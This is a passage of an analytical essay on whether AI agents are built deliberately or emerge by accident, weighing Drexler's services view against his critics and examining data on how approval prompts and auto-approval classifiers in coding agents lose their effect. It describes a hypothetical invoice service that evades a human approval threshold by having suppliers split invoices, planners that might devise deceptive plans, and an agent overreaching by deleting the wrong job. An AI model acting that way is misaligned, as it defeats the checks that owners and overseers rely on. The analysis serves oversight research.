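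Several incentives push firms to hand work and authority to AI. Firms that insist on strict human oversight will probably be slower and make worse decisions than firms that hand over authority. Copying an AI system requires only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers must follow safety rules and pay their workers minimum wages and social security contributions, but few comparable obligations apply to AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the change harder to avoid even before the technology is ready. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their positions to people who don't.

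Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop this even if they notice it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have protected the workers.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), finds this scenario too mechanical, because all the feedback in it reinforces the process and none slows it down. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose twice, when they invent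 a technology and when they adopt it.

Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out a lot of politics. He argues that the future could go in more ways than Kulveit and colleagues allow, but he doesn't show that competition won't push firms towards automation. If protest leads to a law on human oversight, it will be because people saw what was happening and decided what to do about it. His criticism therefore supports a version of Drexler's view in which societies, more than individual developers, make the choice. The owner of a single firm still has to compete under whatever rules exist.

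### Agents as the cheapest way to get services

Carlsmith's argument from available techniques is that some developers who only want good services may still find that the best way to make them is to build something more like an agent. There are too many useful tasks to automate one at a time, and developers may not have much data for most of them. It could be more efficient to train one system that learns new tasks from very few examples. The best way to do that might be to train a planner with a broad picture of how the world works, then adapt it to particular jobs.

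Ngo gave two reasons to doubt that separate services could keep up. The first is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments on Drexler, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and reading, that changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand an idea and another write the essay about it. The second is that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need similar faculties, it's wasteful to build each service separately.

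Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. If the individual services are powerful, it is hard to make sure that each of them is safe. If they are weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. Combining them also requires someone or something to choose which services to use for a new task and check that they are working. Ngo imagined an "overseer" service for this job. It would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complicated plans for as long as they took, so it would be hard to keep bounded. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

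Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about how much this division reduces performance. Shah and Drexler argued about the same thing in letters that Shah partly published. Shah held that, with enough data and computing power, a single system that learns a whole task from beginning to end will outperform a collection of parts that people can understand separately. He thought so mainly because such systems had recently overtaken more structured ones at recognising images and processing language. Drexler replied that a broad range of abilities involves many different tasks, most of them largely unrelated, so that a system that designs molecules, for example, gains almost nothing from a direct connection to one that reads ancient Greek.

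Two years later Shah put his view more carefully. He expected people to do the most complex tasks at any given time with structured combinations of services. Single systems would gradually take over those tasks, while people used combinations for even harder ones. This fits what has happened since quite well. General models have been replacing specialised programs, and developers have been combining copies of those models for larger jobs.

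But a model with many abilities may still answer one question and stop, so breadth does not guarantee agency. The argument from technique works only if the training that makes models good at long tasks also makes them pursue goals, and that depends on how developers train them. If the training does have this effect, the case resembles the flammable table. The developer deliberately builds a capable model, and whether the agency is accidental depends on whether she knew it would come with the capability.

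### A plan maker and a plan executor

Turning services into an agent may require no new technique. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this possibility in a long exchange with Shah beneath Shah's summary.

Drexler's reassurance about defences depended on a period of "unopposed preparation" before the first AGI agent, but Wei Dai saw no reason to expect one. As soon as services were good enough to build the defences, somebody could combine a few services into an agent or use them to design one, so agents would arrive at almost the same time as the services. Drexler saw no compelling practical reason for anyone to build such an agent, but Wei Dai thought the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be reason enough for many people.

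Shah suspected that Drexler would deny that such an agent could take over, because it would not be much more capable than the pool of services. Wei Dai answered that special defences against it would then be unnecessary, although Drexler discusses them at length. Wei Dai guessed that Drexler expected AGI agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. He asked why somebody couldn't just take a plan maker, connect it to a plan executor, and connect that to the internet.

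At first Shah thought that the combination would have no reason to acquire resources or protect itself, as a dangerous agent might, because both of its parts do bounded jobs. The plan maker thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and the plan executor performs the next step. Wei Dai asked what would happen if somebody told the plan maker to cure cancer. An hour is long enough to produce a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even one that causes human extinction. A person who read the plan could reject it, but somebody in a hurry to build an agent would remove the part that makes plans readable and have the plan maker write directly for the executor.

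Shah admitted that he had said the wrong thing and retreated to the claim that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan, not to the service that wrote it. He felt that this would be easier to deal with but could not quite say why. Later he argued more definitely that nobody would have trained the combined system to pursue a single goal, so what it pursued would depend on what people asked for. He added that people could inspect its plans or compare them with a model of what humans approve of, which they could not do with the opaque, unified agent Drexler had in mind.

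Shah and Wei Dai never settled how much harder it is to build an agent than to build the services. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone. Wei Dai looked through the sections of the report that Shah had recommended and found that most of them argued only that agents would not come *before* services. He thought one paragraph argued that agents were more complex because their developers must integrate everything into one system, but he saw no reason why that should add much difficulty.

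Codex and similar products have since shown that Wei Dai was right about how easy the connection is, because they run on a fairly simple loop. But a coding agent that works for an afternoon is still far from one that pursues a single goal for years, so the loop alone doesn't show that Drexler's period of preparation would disappear. Shah's safeguards are still available wherever a system writes its plans in plain language, though they help only if somebody reads the plans or builds a reliable way to check them.

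Wei Dai's argument is about building an agent deliberately, because the person who connects the service that makes plans to the one that carries them out knows what the connection is for. It is still a problem for Drexler, since a rule against building agents would have to stop everyone who can connect two services. If one ordinary connection is enough to make an agent, someone could also easily make that connection for another reason, such as convenience.

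### Planning that nobody asked for

Carlsmith's remaining reason is that agents could arise entirely by accident. Developers who optimise a system for a task unrelated to agency, such as predicting text, might end up with one that plans internally, because planning is a good way of doing the task. They might not be able to tell. A system could also work out strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. Separate modules could interact in unforeseen ways and together behave like an agent. Carlsmith thinks unwanted planning is more likely the more useful planning is, so this argument depends partly on the argument about demand.

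Gwern considered a related danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but people with goals wrote much of that text, and a system that predicts what such people write next has to reproduce some of their planning. A model can therefore learn to imitate an agent while being trained for something else. GPT-3 may still have had no goals when nobody asked it to imitate an agent, and Carlsmith left open whether a system like it plans at all.

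For agency that comes from the interaction of parts, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, offer a definition that applies to whole systems. A system has what they call *functional agency* if it does three things:

- It generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions lead to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relationship changes, so that it keeps making progress towards the objective.

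A thermostat meets only the first condition. It turns the heating on and off, but it has no model of what heating does and can't adjust if a radiator breaks. A language model on its own meets the second only weakly, because it has learned which responses tend to go with which prompts, not what happens when it acts. Miehling and colleagues argue that once such models can use tools and observe the results, exchange information with one another and receive corrections from people, the whole system can have more agency than any of its parts. They argue that it can also pose more risk than tests of single models would reveal.

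Agency can belong to a system of modules rather than to any one of them, even when someone built the system to have it. In Carlsmith's example, one module proposes business plans, another predicts their effect on a company's earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the modules is trying to make the company money, but together they are. Carlsmith points out that this is not "emergent" in the sense of accidental, because the designer assembled the modules to do an executive's job.

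The same arrangement could be an accident only if nobody involved saw the whole of it. That is hard to imagine when one team designs all four modules, but easier with the shopkeeper's program, where two firms and the shopkeeper each made some of the decisions.

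## What counts as building an agent on purpose

Everyone who changed the shopkeeper's program did so on purpose, but none of them set out to build an agent. Drexler could call this a series of design choices and his critics could call it an accident, so part of their disagreement is about what "deliberate" means.

Other writers define building on purpose too broadly or too narrowly. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that, as long as there is no AGI, whatever an AI system does results mainly from design decisions, including random factors and errors. If errors count as design decisions, no agent can ever arise by accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that tools "naturally evolve toward agency" because complex tasks require it and customers don't want to manage every step. If responding to an incentive counts as evolution, no agent is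 ever anyone's choice. But tools change only when people change them, and a customer who buys a more independent program to save work has made a choice.

### Wanted, foreseen, overlooked and unforeseeable agents

It helps to separate four cases. The division is only an aid to analysis, and neither side of the dispute uses it.

- An agent is *wanted* if the builder sets out to make one.
- It is *foreseen* if the builder wants something else and knows that an agent will come with it, like Carlsmith's carpenter who knows that the cheap wood is flammable.
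- It is *overlooked* if the builder could have seen it coming but did not look.
- It is *unforeseeable* if nobody could have seen it coming with the knowledge of the time.

A wanted agent is built on purpose, and an overlooked or unforeseeable one emerges by accident. A foreseen agent is partly both, because its builder knows what the result will be but makes the decision for another reason.

Both sides can cite the foreseen and the overlooked agents as evidence. Drexler's supporters can point out that somebody could have prevented these agents, and the critics can point out that nobody wanted them. Both claims can be true, and much of the argument about whether agents are "a choice" consists of each side making its own claim.

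Drexler recommends "deliberate adherence" to the patterns of development that produce services, and he allows that this development could go wrong by "indirectly and inadvertently" giving rise to agents with problematic goals. So on his account, an agent may emerge without anyone deciding to build one, and avoiding that may take a deliberate decision. This is closer to the critics' position than the slogan that agents are a design choice would suggest.

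Whether an agent was overlooked or unforeseeable also depends on when it appeared. In 2019, Wei Dai and Shah could reasonably disagree about what would happen if somebody connected a plan maker to a plan executor, but a firm that does this today can look up the answer.

### The invoice service

Suppose a firm that imports bicycles uses an AI service to read its suppliers' invoices and draft the payments. A clerk compares each draft with the original order and releases the money. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a similar program, which monitors a mailbox, reads the invoices that arrive and prepares drafts, but does not permanently enter an invoice in the accounts unless a person approves it. Microsoft calls this program an autonomous agent, although it stops at a draft, as a service would.

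The finance director then waives approval for payments below 500 euros. Most of these are for parts such as brake cables and inner tubes, and the clerk has not rejected one in a year. The director wants to free the clerk's mornings, and reasons much as the shareholders do in Ngo's story about the chief executive who adds nothing. The waiver gives the service only a little independence so far, because the clerk still uploads the payment file to the bank every Friday. Some finance software already works similarly. Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics* describes agents from Ramp, an American software company, that can approve low-risk expenses by themselves.

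A few months later the head of IT connects the service to the firm's email and bank. The clerk has been saving attachments and uploading files by hand, and once uploaded the same file twice, a mistake the head of IT wants to prevent. The connections give the service more information about its situation and a way to act on it. They also change the effect of the waiver, because a 480-euro payment can now leave the account without anyone seeing it. The finance director agreed to the waiver when the clerk still handled the file, and the head of IT, who has never dealt with invoices, has no reason to think about the waiver.

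Next, an accountant sets the service to run every night, so that the firm stops paying late fees. Before that, somebody had to start each batch. Each run is still a bounded task, but the runs now continue indefinitely.

Finally, the clerk, the most junior of the four people, wants to stop the service from repeatedly paying a haulier that charges twice for the same delivery. The clerk gives the service a memory of past disputes and an instruction to use these records to avoid future ones. This is the most far-reaching of the four changes. The memory lets the results of one night affect the next, and the instruction gives the service, which previously had only one task after another, a goal that it can't complete by processing any single invoice.

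In some products, nobody at the firm has to make this last decision. Ramp's *Fix an invoice once and AP agent remembers forever* describes a memory that learns from every correction a finance team makes and adapts to changes in the team's habits without new rules. This memory turns on automatically for customers on the relevant plan.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and able to operate in open environments, where they must interpret things nobody fully modelled in advance. Each property has precedents in older software, and only the combination in one general-purpose system is new. Standing orders have always paid money without fresh approval, for example, and payroll programs have always run on a schedule. At the bicycle firm, the waiver made the service more autonomous, the connection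 to email opened its environment, the schedule made it persistent and the clerk's instruction gave it a goal. Each person added something familiar to a system that the others were also changing, which helps to explain why nobody was alarmed.

The result could behave in ways that none of them chose. Suppose the records show that most disputes begin with a late payment, and that most late payments are for invoices above 500 euros, which have to wait for the clerk's approval. The service can write emails, so it asks a supplier to bill a 900-euro order as two invoices of 450. The supplier is paid overnight and doesn't complain, and the memory records a success. After six months, many suppliers bill this way and the clerk sees very few invoices. Nobody told the service to get around the approval step. Each of the four people can give a good reason for their own decision, but none of those reasons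 explains what the service is doing.

The firm overlooked this agent. Anyone who had listed the four changes together could have seen that money would leave the firm every night, in pursuit of a standing goal, without a person's approval, but nobody had the job of listing them. The company that sold the software may be in a different position, since it offers all the settings and knows that customers combine them. Ramp calls its memory feature a step towards "zero-touch AP" (accounts payable, the bills that a firm owes). A seller can want an agent that its customer overlooks, so whether an agent was deliberate depends on whose intention is meant.

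Real finance departments are often more careful than this one. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that an agent from the software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks of use by customers. A person or a separate system still had to approve the release of the money. Sellers can also rule out dangerous combinations. Ramp's software can turn a draft into a bill without waiting for a person, but only if the customer has set up someone to approve the bill afterwards. Somebody evidently considered how those two settings would interact, which is the kind of good practice Drexler has in mind. But sellers can rule out only the combinations they have thought of and can see. If the bicycle firm's head of IT writes the connection to the bank, the seller of the invoice service may never learn of it. And where Coupa's customers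 let a separate system approve the release, there may be no person left in the process.

### How little it takes to add agency

The four changes required no research and hardly any money. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about Drexler's ideas, discussed why this might be so in *Agenty AGI: How Tempting?* (2022). He considered a suggestion from an online discussion that intelligence and agency are independent, and that intelligence is the hard part, while adding agency is more like writing a good prompt. McCluskey thought this was mostly correct under Drexler's definition of agency, in which software becomes more of an agent as its goals cover more areas and longer periods. He thought the remaining difficulty was mostly working out what people want, and that expertise in mathematics or computer science would not help much with that.

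Coding agents have since provided a good test. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *How coding agents work* that the simplest loop for running one takes only a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, describe an agent with a core of about 100 lines and a command line as its only tool. They had helped build a much more elaborate agent in 2024, and found a year later that better models had made much of it unnecessary.

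For *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the testing company Vals AI ran this small program with dozens of models on 500 real software faults. The weakest model repaired 7.8% of them and the strongest, Claude Opus 5, repaired 97%. The program was the same each time, so nearly all of that difference came from the models. Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 88.6% of the faults in the small program and 85.8% in Claude Code, which is more elaborate, though it worked faster in Claude Code and at about a third of the cost.

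These results show that a short loop is enough to turn a strong model into a capable agent for bounded tasks. They don't show that agency and intelligence are independent, because developers may have trained the strong models to work in such loops. If so, part of the agency came from expensive training that took place before anyone wrote the 100 lines.

To the extent that agency is easy to add, this supports Drexler in one respect. Nobody has to build an agent to get the intelligence, which the bicycle firm had from the beginning. The firm can also easily reverse its decisions by switching off the nightly schedule or restoring the approvals. McCluskey applied similar reasoning to high-frequency trading. A firm could tell an AI system to maximise its returns over many years, or it could finish all the learning and strategic decisions beforehand, with people involved, and then run a program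 that only computes the next number it has to produce. He expected this second, safer design to bring the same benefits in most cases.

But people tend to notice what they are building because it is expensive. Nobody builds a power station by accident, since somebody has to find the money, hire the engineers and sign the contracts, and at each step someone can ask what it is for. A change that takes an afternoon requires none of these steps. The bicycle firm, for example, examined the connection to its bank less closely than it examines an invoice for 501 euros.

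McCluskey used an imaginary pizza company as a comparison. While he runs it alone, he makes every decision. With a few hundred employees, he can still control all its policies, but this takes up most of his attention. With thousands, he has to delegate, and the company becomes somewhat like a weak agent. To build a larger business empire, he has to invest in many companies and reward those that promise the most profit, without looking closely at how they spend their money. By then he has clearly gone beyond the limits that Drexler wants for services, although he has only given up supervision he no longer had time for. McCluskey concluded that the cost of supervision will also tempt people to make AI systems more like agents. He took the comparison as weak evidence that they would put off the risky steps until the systems were already superhuman. If the leading developers were reasonably responsible,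 he expected human-level services to arrive between a few months and ten years before general AI systems with broad goals.

### What the dispute turns on

Even when the meanings of "deliberate" are kept separate, the two sides disagree about how common each kind of agent is. The answer depends on several factual questions.

One question is whether people remove approvals by decision or by drift. The finance director's waiver was a decision, with a date and a name attached. A clerk who keeps clicking "approve" without reading the drafts removes the same check without anybody deciding to. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Ramp's *Agentmaxxing for Intake-to-pay* reports that customers accept about 90% of its agent's recommendations on approvals, which could mean that the recommendations are good or that people have stopped checking them. A firm can control decisions by requiring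 a signature, but to notice drift it has to monitor how people use the approval step.

It also matters whether training makes the parts into agents. In the bicycle firm's case, all the agency came from settings, so the firm could remove it by changing them back. If training has given a model a tendency to pursue results, some of the agency will remain after the firm restores every setting. A customer who thinks she is buying only a planner would then be getting an agent.

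People made every connection in the invoice example, but a model that can obtain new access, start other models or change its own schedule could add a part of agency that no person chose for any reason. If this were common, it would be a much bigger problem for Drexler's view than the invoice example, because people would no longer have chosen every step.

The remaining question is whether anyone can detect the change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that people should assess agency from patterns of behaviour over time and not only from a system's components, because a single action does not show whether the system is keeping to a commitment or respecting a boundary. An auditor who looked at one payment of 450 euros would find nothing wrong, and would need months of payments to see that large orders are now split in two. A list of the service's settings would give an earlier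 warning, but would not show whether the service had begun to act on the opportunity. If firms can detect such changes early, they can prevent most overlooked agents, and Drexler's advice can work even for people who do not know they are building one. The advice comes too late if the evidence appears only after months of payments.

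## How human approval steps are removed from AI tools

The best evidence on whether people give up approval steps deliberately or by drifting into it comes from coding agents. Software engineers were the first to use agents in large numbers, and the companies that sell coding agents can count what users click. The fullest record comes from Claude Code, which at first required users to approve nearly every action. Many users clicked "yes" out of habit or turned the prompts off. Anthropic then offered a second model that approves actions in the user's place, and made this the default in August 2026.

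### Too many questions

Claude Code's original settings required it to ask for permission before writing to a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls these settings "purposefully conservative" but says they prevent users from starting a large task and walking away.

OpenAI's Codex asked for approval less often because it worked inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer where it could read files, edit a chosen folder and run ordinary commands. It had to ask only before doing something outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 720 would still have had to wait for a person. Many such requests are for routine actions, such as fetching something from the web.

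Approval prompts are also hard to answer well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command can look routine but have effects that the line doesn't show.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approval prompts and then surveyed a larger group. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool. Another said that with three hours left to deliver work, they would read nothing and ship whatever passed a test. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permissions questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of them said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6%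 said they look harder at requests to change files, delete them or gain extra privileges.

Users who tire of approval prompts can also turn them off. Claude Code lets users click "don't ask again", write rules that allow certain commands, or start the program with a switch called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules had much the same effect. About 62% of users had either skipped permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI, who presumably know the risks better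 than most users.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and auto-approval played a part in 80 of them. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for letting an agent do anything without asking.) The reports don't show how risky auto-approval is, because people don't file reports about sessions that went well. They do suggest that people choose it to avoid approval prompts, which can number in the hundreds in one session.

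### What experienced users do

In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that users slowly come to trust the tool. It also notes that the tool asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may have needed time to change the settings. The mix of users studied could also explain part of the rise. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have wanted to give the tool more independence from the start, while cautious people used it less or gave it up.

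Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. This makes sense if they had switched from approving every step, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the program run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, and that what matters is being in a position to intervene.

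The reasons for the interruptions make this less reassuring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions steer the work, and they don't show whether the user would notice a dangerous action in time. Unlike an approval step, an interruption often comes after the action, when the user can still fix a mistake in a draft but can't take back an email that has been sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so for most actions a late correction is good enough.

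People were also less involved in harder work. Through the same interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The growth in Claude Code's longest turns is also consistent with people intervening less.

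The model now makes some of the decisions about when to stop. On the most complex tasks, Claude paused to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but they depend on how Anthropic trains the model, and a user can't check them in a settings menu.

### A model in the person's place

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a middle path between constant approval prompts and none. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Claude can read files, and edit files inside the project, without any check. Most other actions go to a *classifier*, a language model that only allows or blocks actions. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's requested actions, but not Claude's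 explanations, so that Claude cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for cases where Claude goes too far while trying to help. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

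In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

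In April, OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in which a separate model approves or refuses requests to act outside the sandbox. In the illustrative sample, it approved 713 of 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stops roughly 200 times less often overall. Within OpenAI, most use of the desktop version was soon in this mode. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes Auto-review as a feature that someone has to turn on.

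Anthropic went further. In July it made auto mode available to every Claude Code user, and from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Large organisations and API users still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. According to the *Permission modes* page of the product's documentation, some sessions still start in manual mode. On 22 October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, which extends the change well beyond programming.

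### What an approval rate can tell

When Anthropic explained how it had built auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users click reflexively. They may well do so, but the rate would also be high if nearly all the requests were safe.

Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous requests that a user refuses, and f the share of safe requests that the user refuses for other reasons, such as preferring a different method. The approval rate is then

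A = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c)

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the safe ones. A user who refuses every dangerous request approves 96.9% of all requests, while a user who never notices a dangerous request approves 97.0%. That difference is too small to tell the two users apart by their approval rates.

Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, more than people do, but this isn't evidence that it fails to examine them. The rise in users' approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become more careless or Claude may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

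The catch rate, c, is the figure that matters, but it is hard to measure in ordinary use because dangerous requests are rare and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. To measure it, a company has to plant dangerous requests and count how many are caught.

### The test behind the new default

Before it changed the default, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

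The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. The remaining combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
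| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that required both the person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone, so the person added almost nothing in this test. A company can't run a trial like this on the chief executive in Ngo's story, but it can test an approval step a thousand times.

Testers also became less vigilant as the sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

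The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An engineer protecting her own company's customer database might check commands more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take extra care, and these commands were obviously dangerous. The gap is large enough that the setting probably doesn't explain all of it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in removing approval steps, because the agents it sells for long-running work are worth more to customers when they don't have to wait for a person. In its announcement of the new default, Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

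Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and they may prefer manual approval for work in which mistakes do the most damage. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm. Anthropic did bring in outside testers, including Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and strengthened the classifier in response to their attacks. The share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

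In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well auto mode resists attacks.

An independent experiment suggests that people are sometimes more attentive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or publicly announcing that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, more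 than four times the rate in Anthropic's test.

The two figures measure different things, since some of Yan's seven actions were almost harmless, such as phoning the airport, which most people were happy to allow. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Someone who sees a bad request every minute has a reason to keep reading the prompts, while a programmer may see one in a month. The low catch rate in Anthropic's test is therefore due as much to the design of the prompts and the rarity of danger as to the people answering them.

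Asking fewer questions did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the participant for approval. The ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9% of those cases.

### Plans and rules

Claude Code's users seem to hand over tactical decisions and keep the strategic ones, as Drexler expected. They refuse 3% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar split in about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, based on a model's sorting of the decisions in each. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the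 work.

This is the best support so far for Drexler's forecast. The rejection of plans is more informative than the approval of commands, because people who approved by reflex would not reject 39% of plans. But they may reject a plan because Claude misunderstood them or because they had a better idea, so the rejection rate shows that people read plans, not that they would notice a dangerous one. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because it planted dangerous commands rather than dangerous plans.

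The plans are also small. A plan to rebuild a checkout form is strategic only compared with the commands that carry it out, whereas Drexler meant decisions that guide an organisation for years. The study of planning decisions also left out sessions that run without a person present. Those sessions make up a substantial share of use, and people would be least likely to make the plans in them.

A standing rule about what an agent is allowed to do may be a better analogy to a strategic decision. Yan asked a third group to set such rules before the simulated day began. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information). They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the moment of action. When the assistant then overreached and asked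 for approval, they approved 133 of 199 requests. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action without setting rules. Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Some professionals are stricter about what they let agents do without approval. Vorwerck interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode every day. One, at the payroll company Gusto, switches back to checking each step when Claude can alter the systems that customers rely on. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets agents run experiments from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. but reads Claude's comments on a colleague's code before they go out. Anthropic chose to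 feature these customers, so they may be unusually thoughtful. Their habits fit Drexler's expectation that people will keep making the decisions in which a mistake would harm them most.

### Drift and decision

The history of the approval step supports both accounts of how agents arise. For most users, the step lost its effect gradually, without a deliberate choice. None of the testers decided that dangerous commands should run unread, yet 910 of them approved one. The step still appeared on the screen after it had largely stopped working, so a measure of autonomy based only on settings would have missed the change. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference, and that designers should not treat them as permission to stop asking.

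Anthropic's change of default, by contrast, was a deliberate decision made on a known date, and the company published its reasons. It tested the alternatives, notified users and let them switch back. It also said it wanted to enable "longer-running autonomous work", so under the earlier division this is a case where the developer wanted a more independent agent.

The drift was much of the reason Anthropic decided to remove the prompts. They had stopped protecting people, so removing them seemed likely to do little harm. Some customers had begun to build their own replacements before auto mode existed. The engineer at Nuro, for example, had started on a program that sent each of Claude's actions to a small model, which approved about 90% of them and passed the sensitive ones to a person.

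Users who had never chosen a default and opened Claude Code on 15 August saw a notice and began their session in auto mode. They could switch back by pressing two keys. But people who approve 97% of the prompts they see may not read notices closely either, so they could miss the switch to an agent even though the seller intended it.

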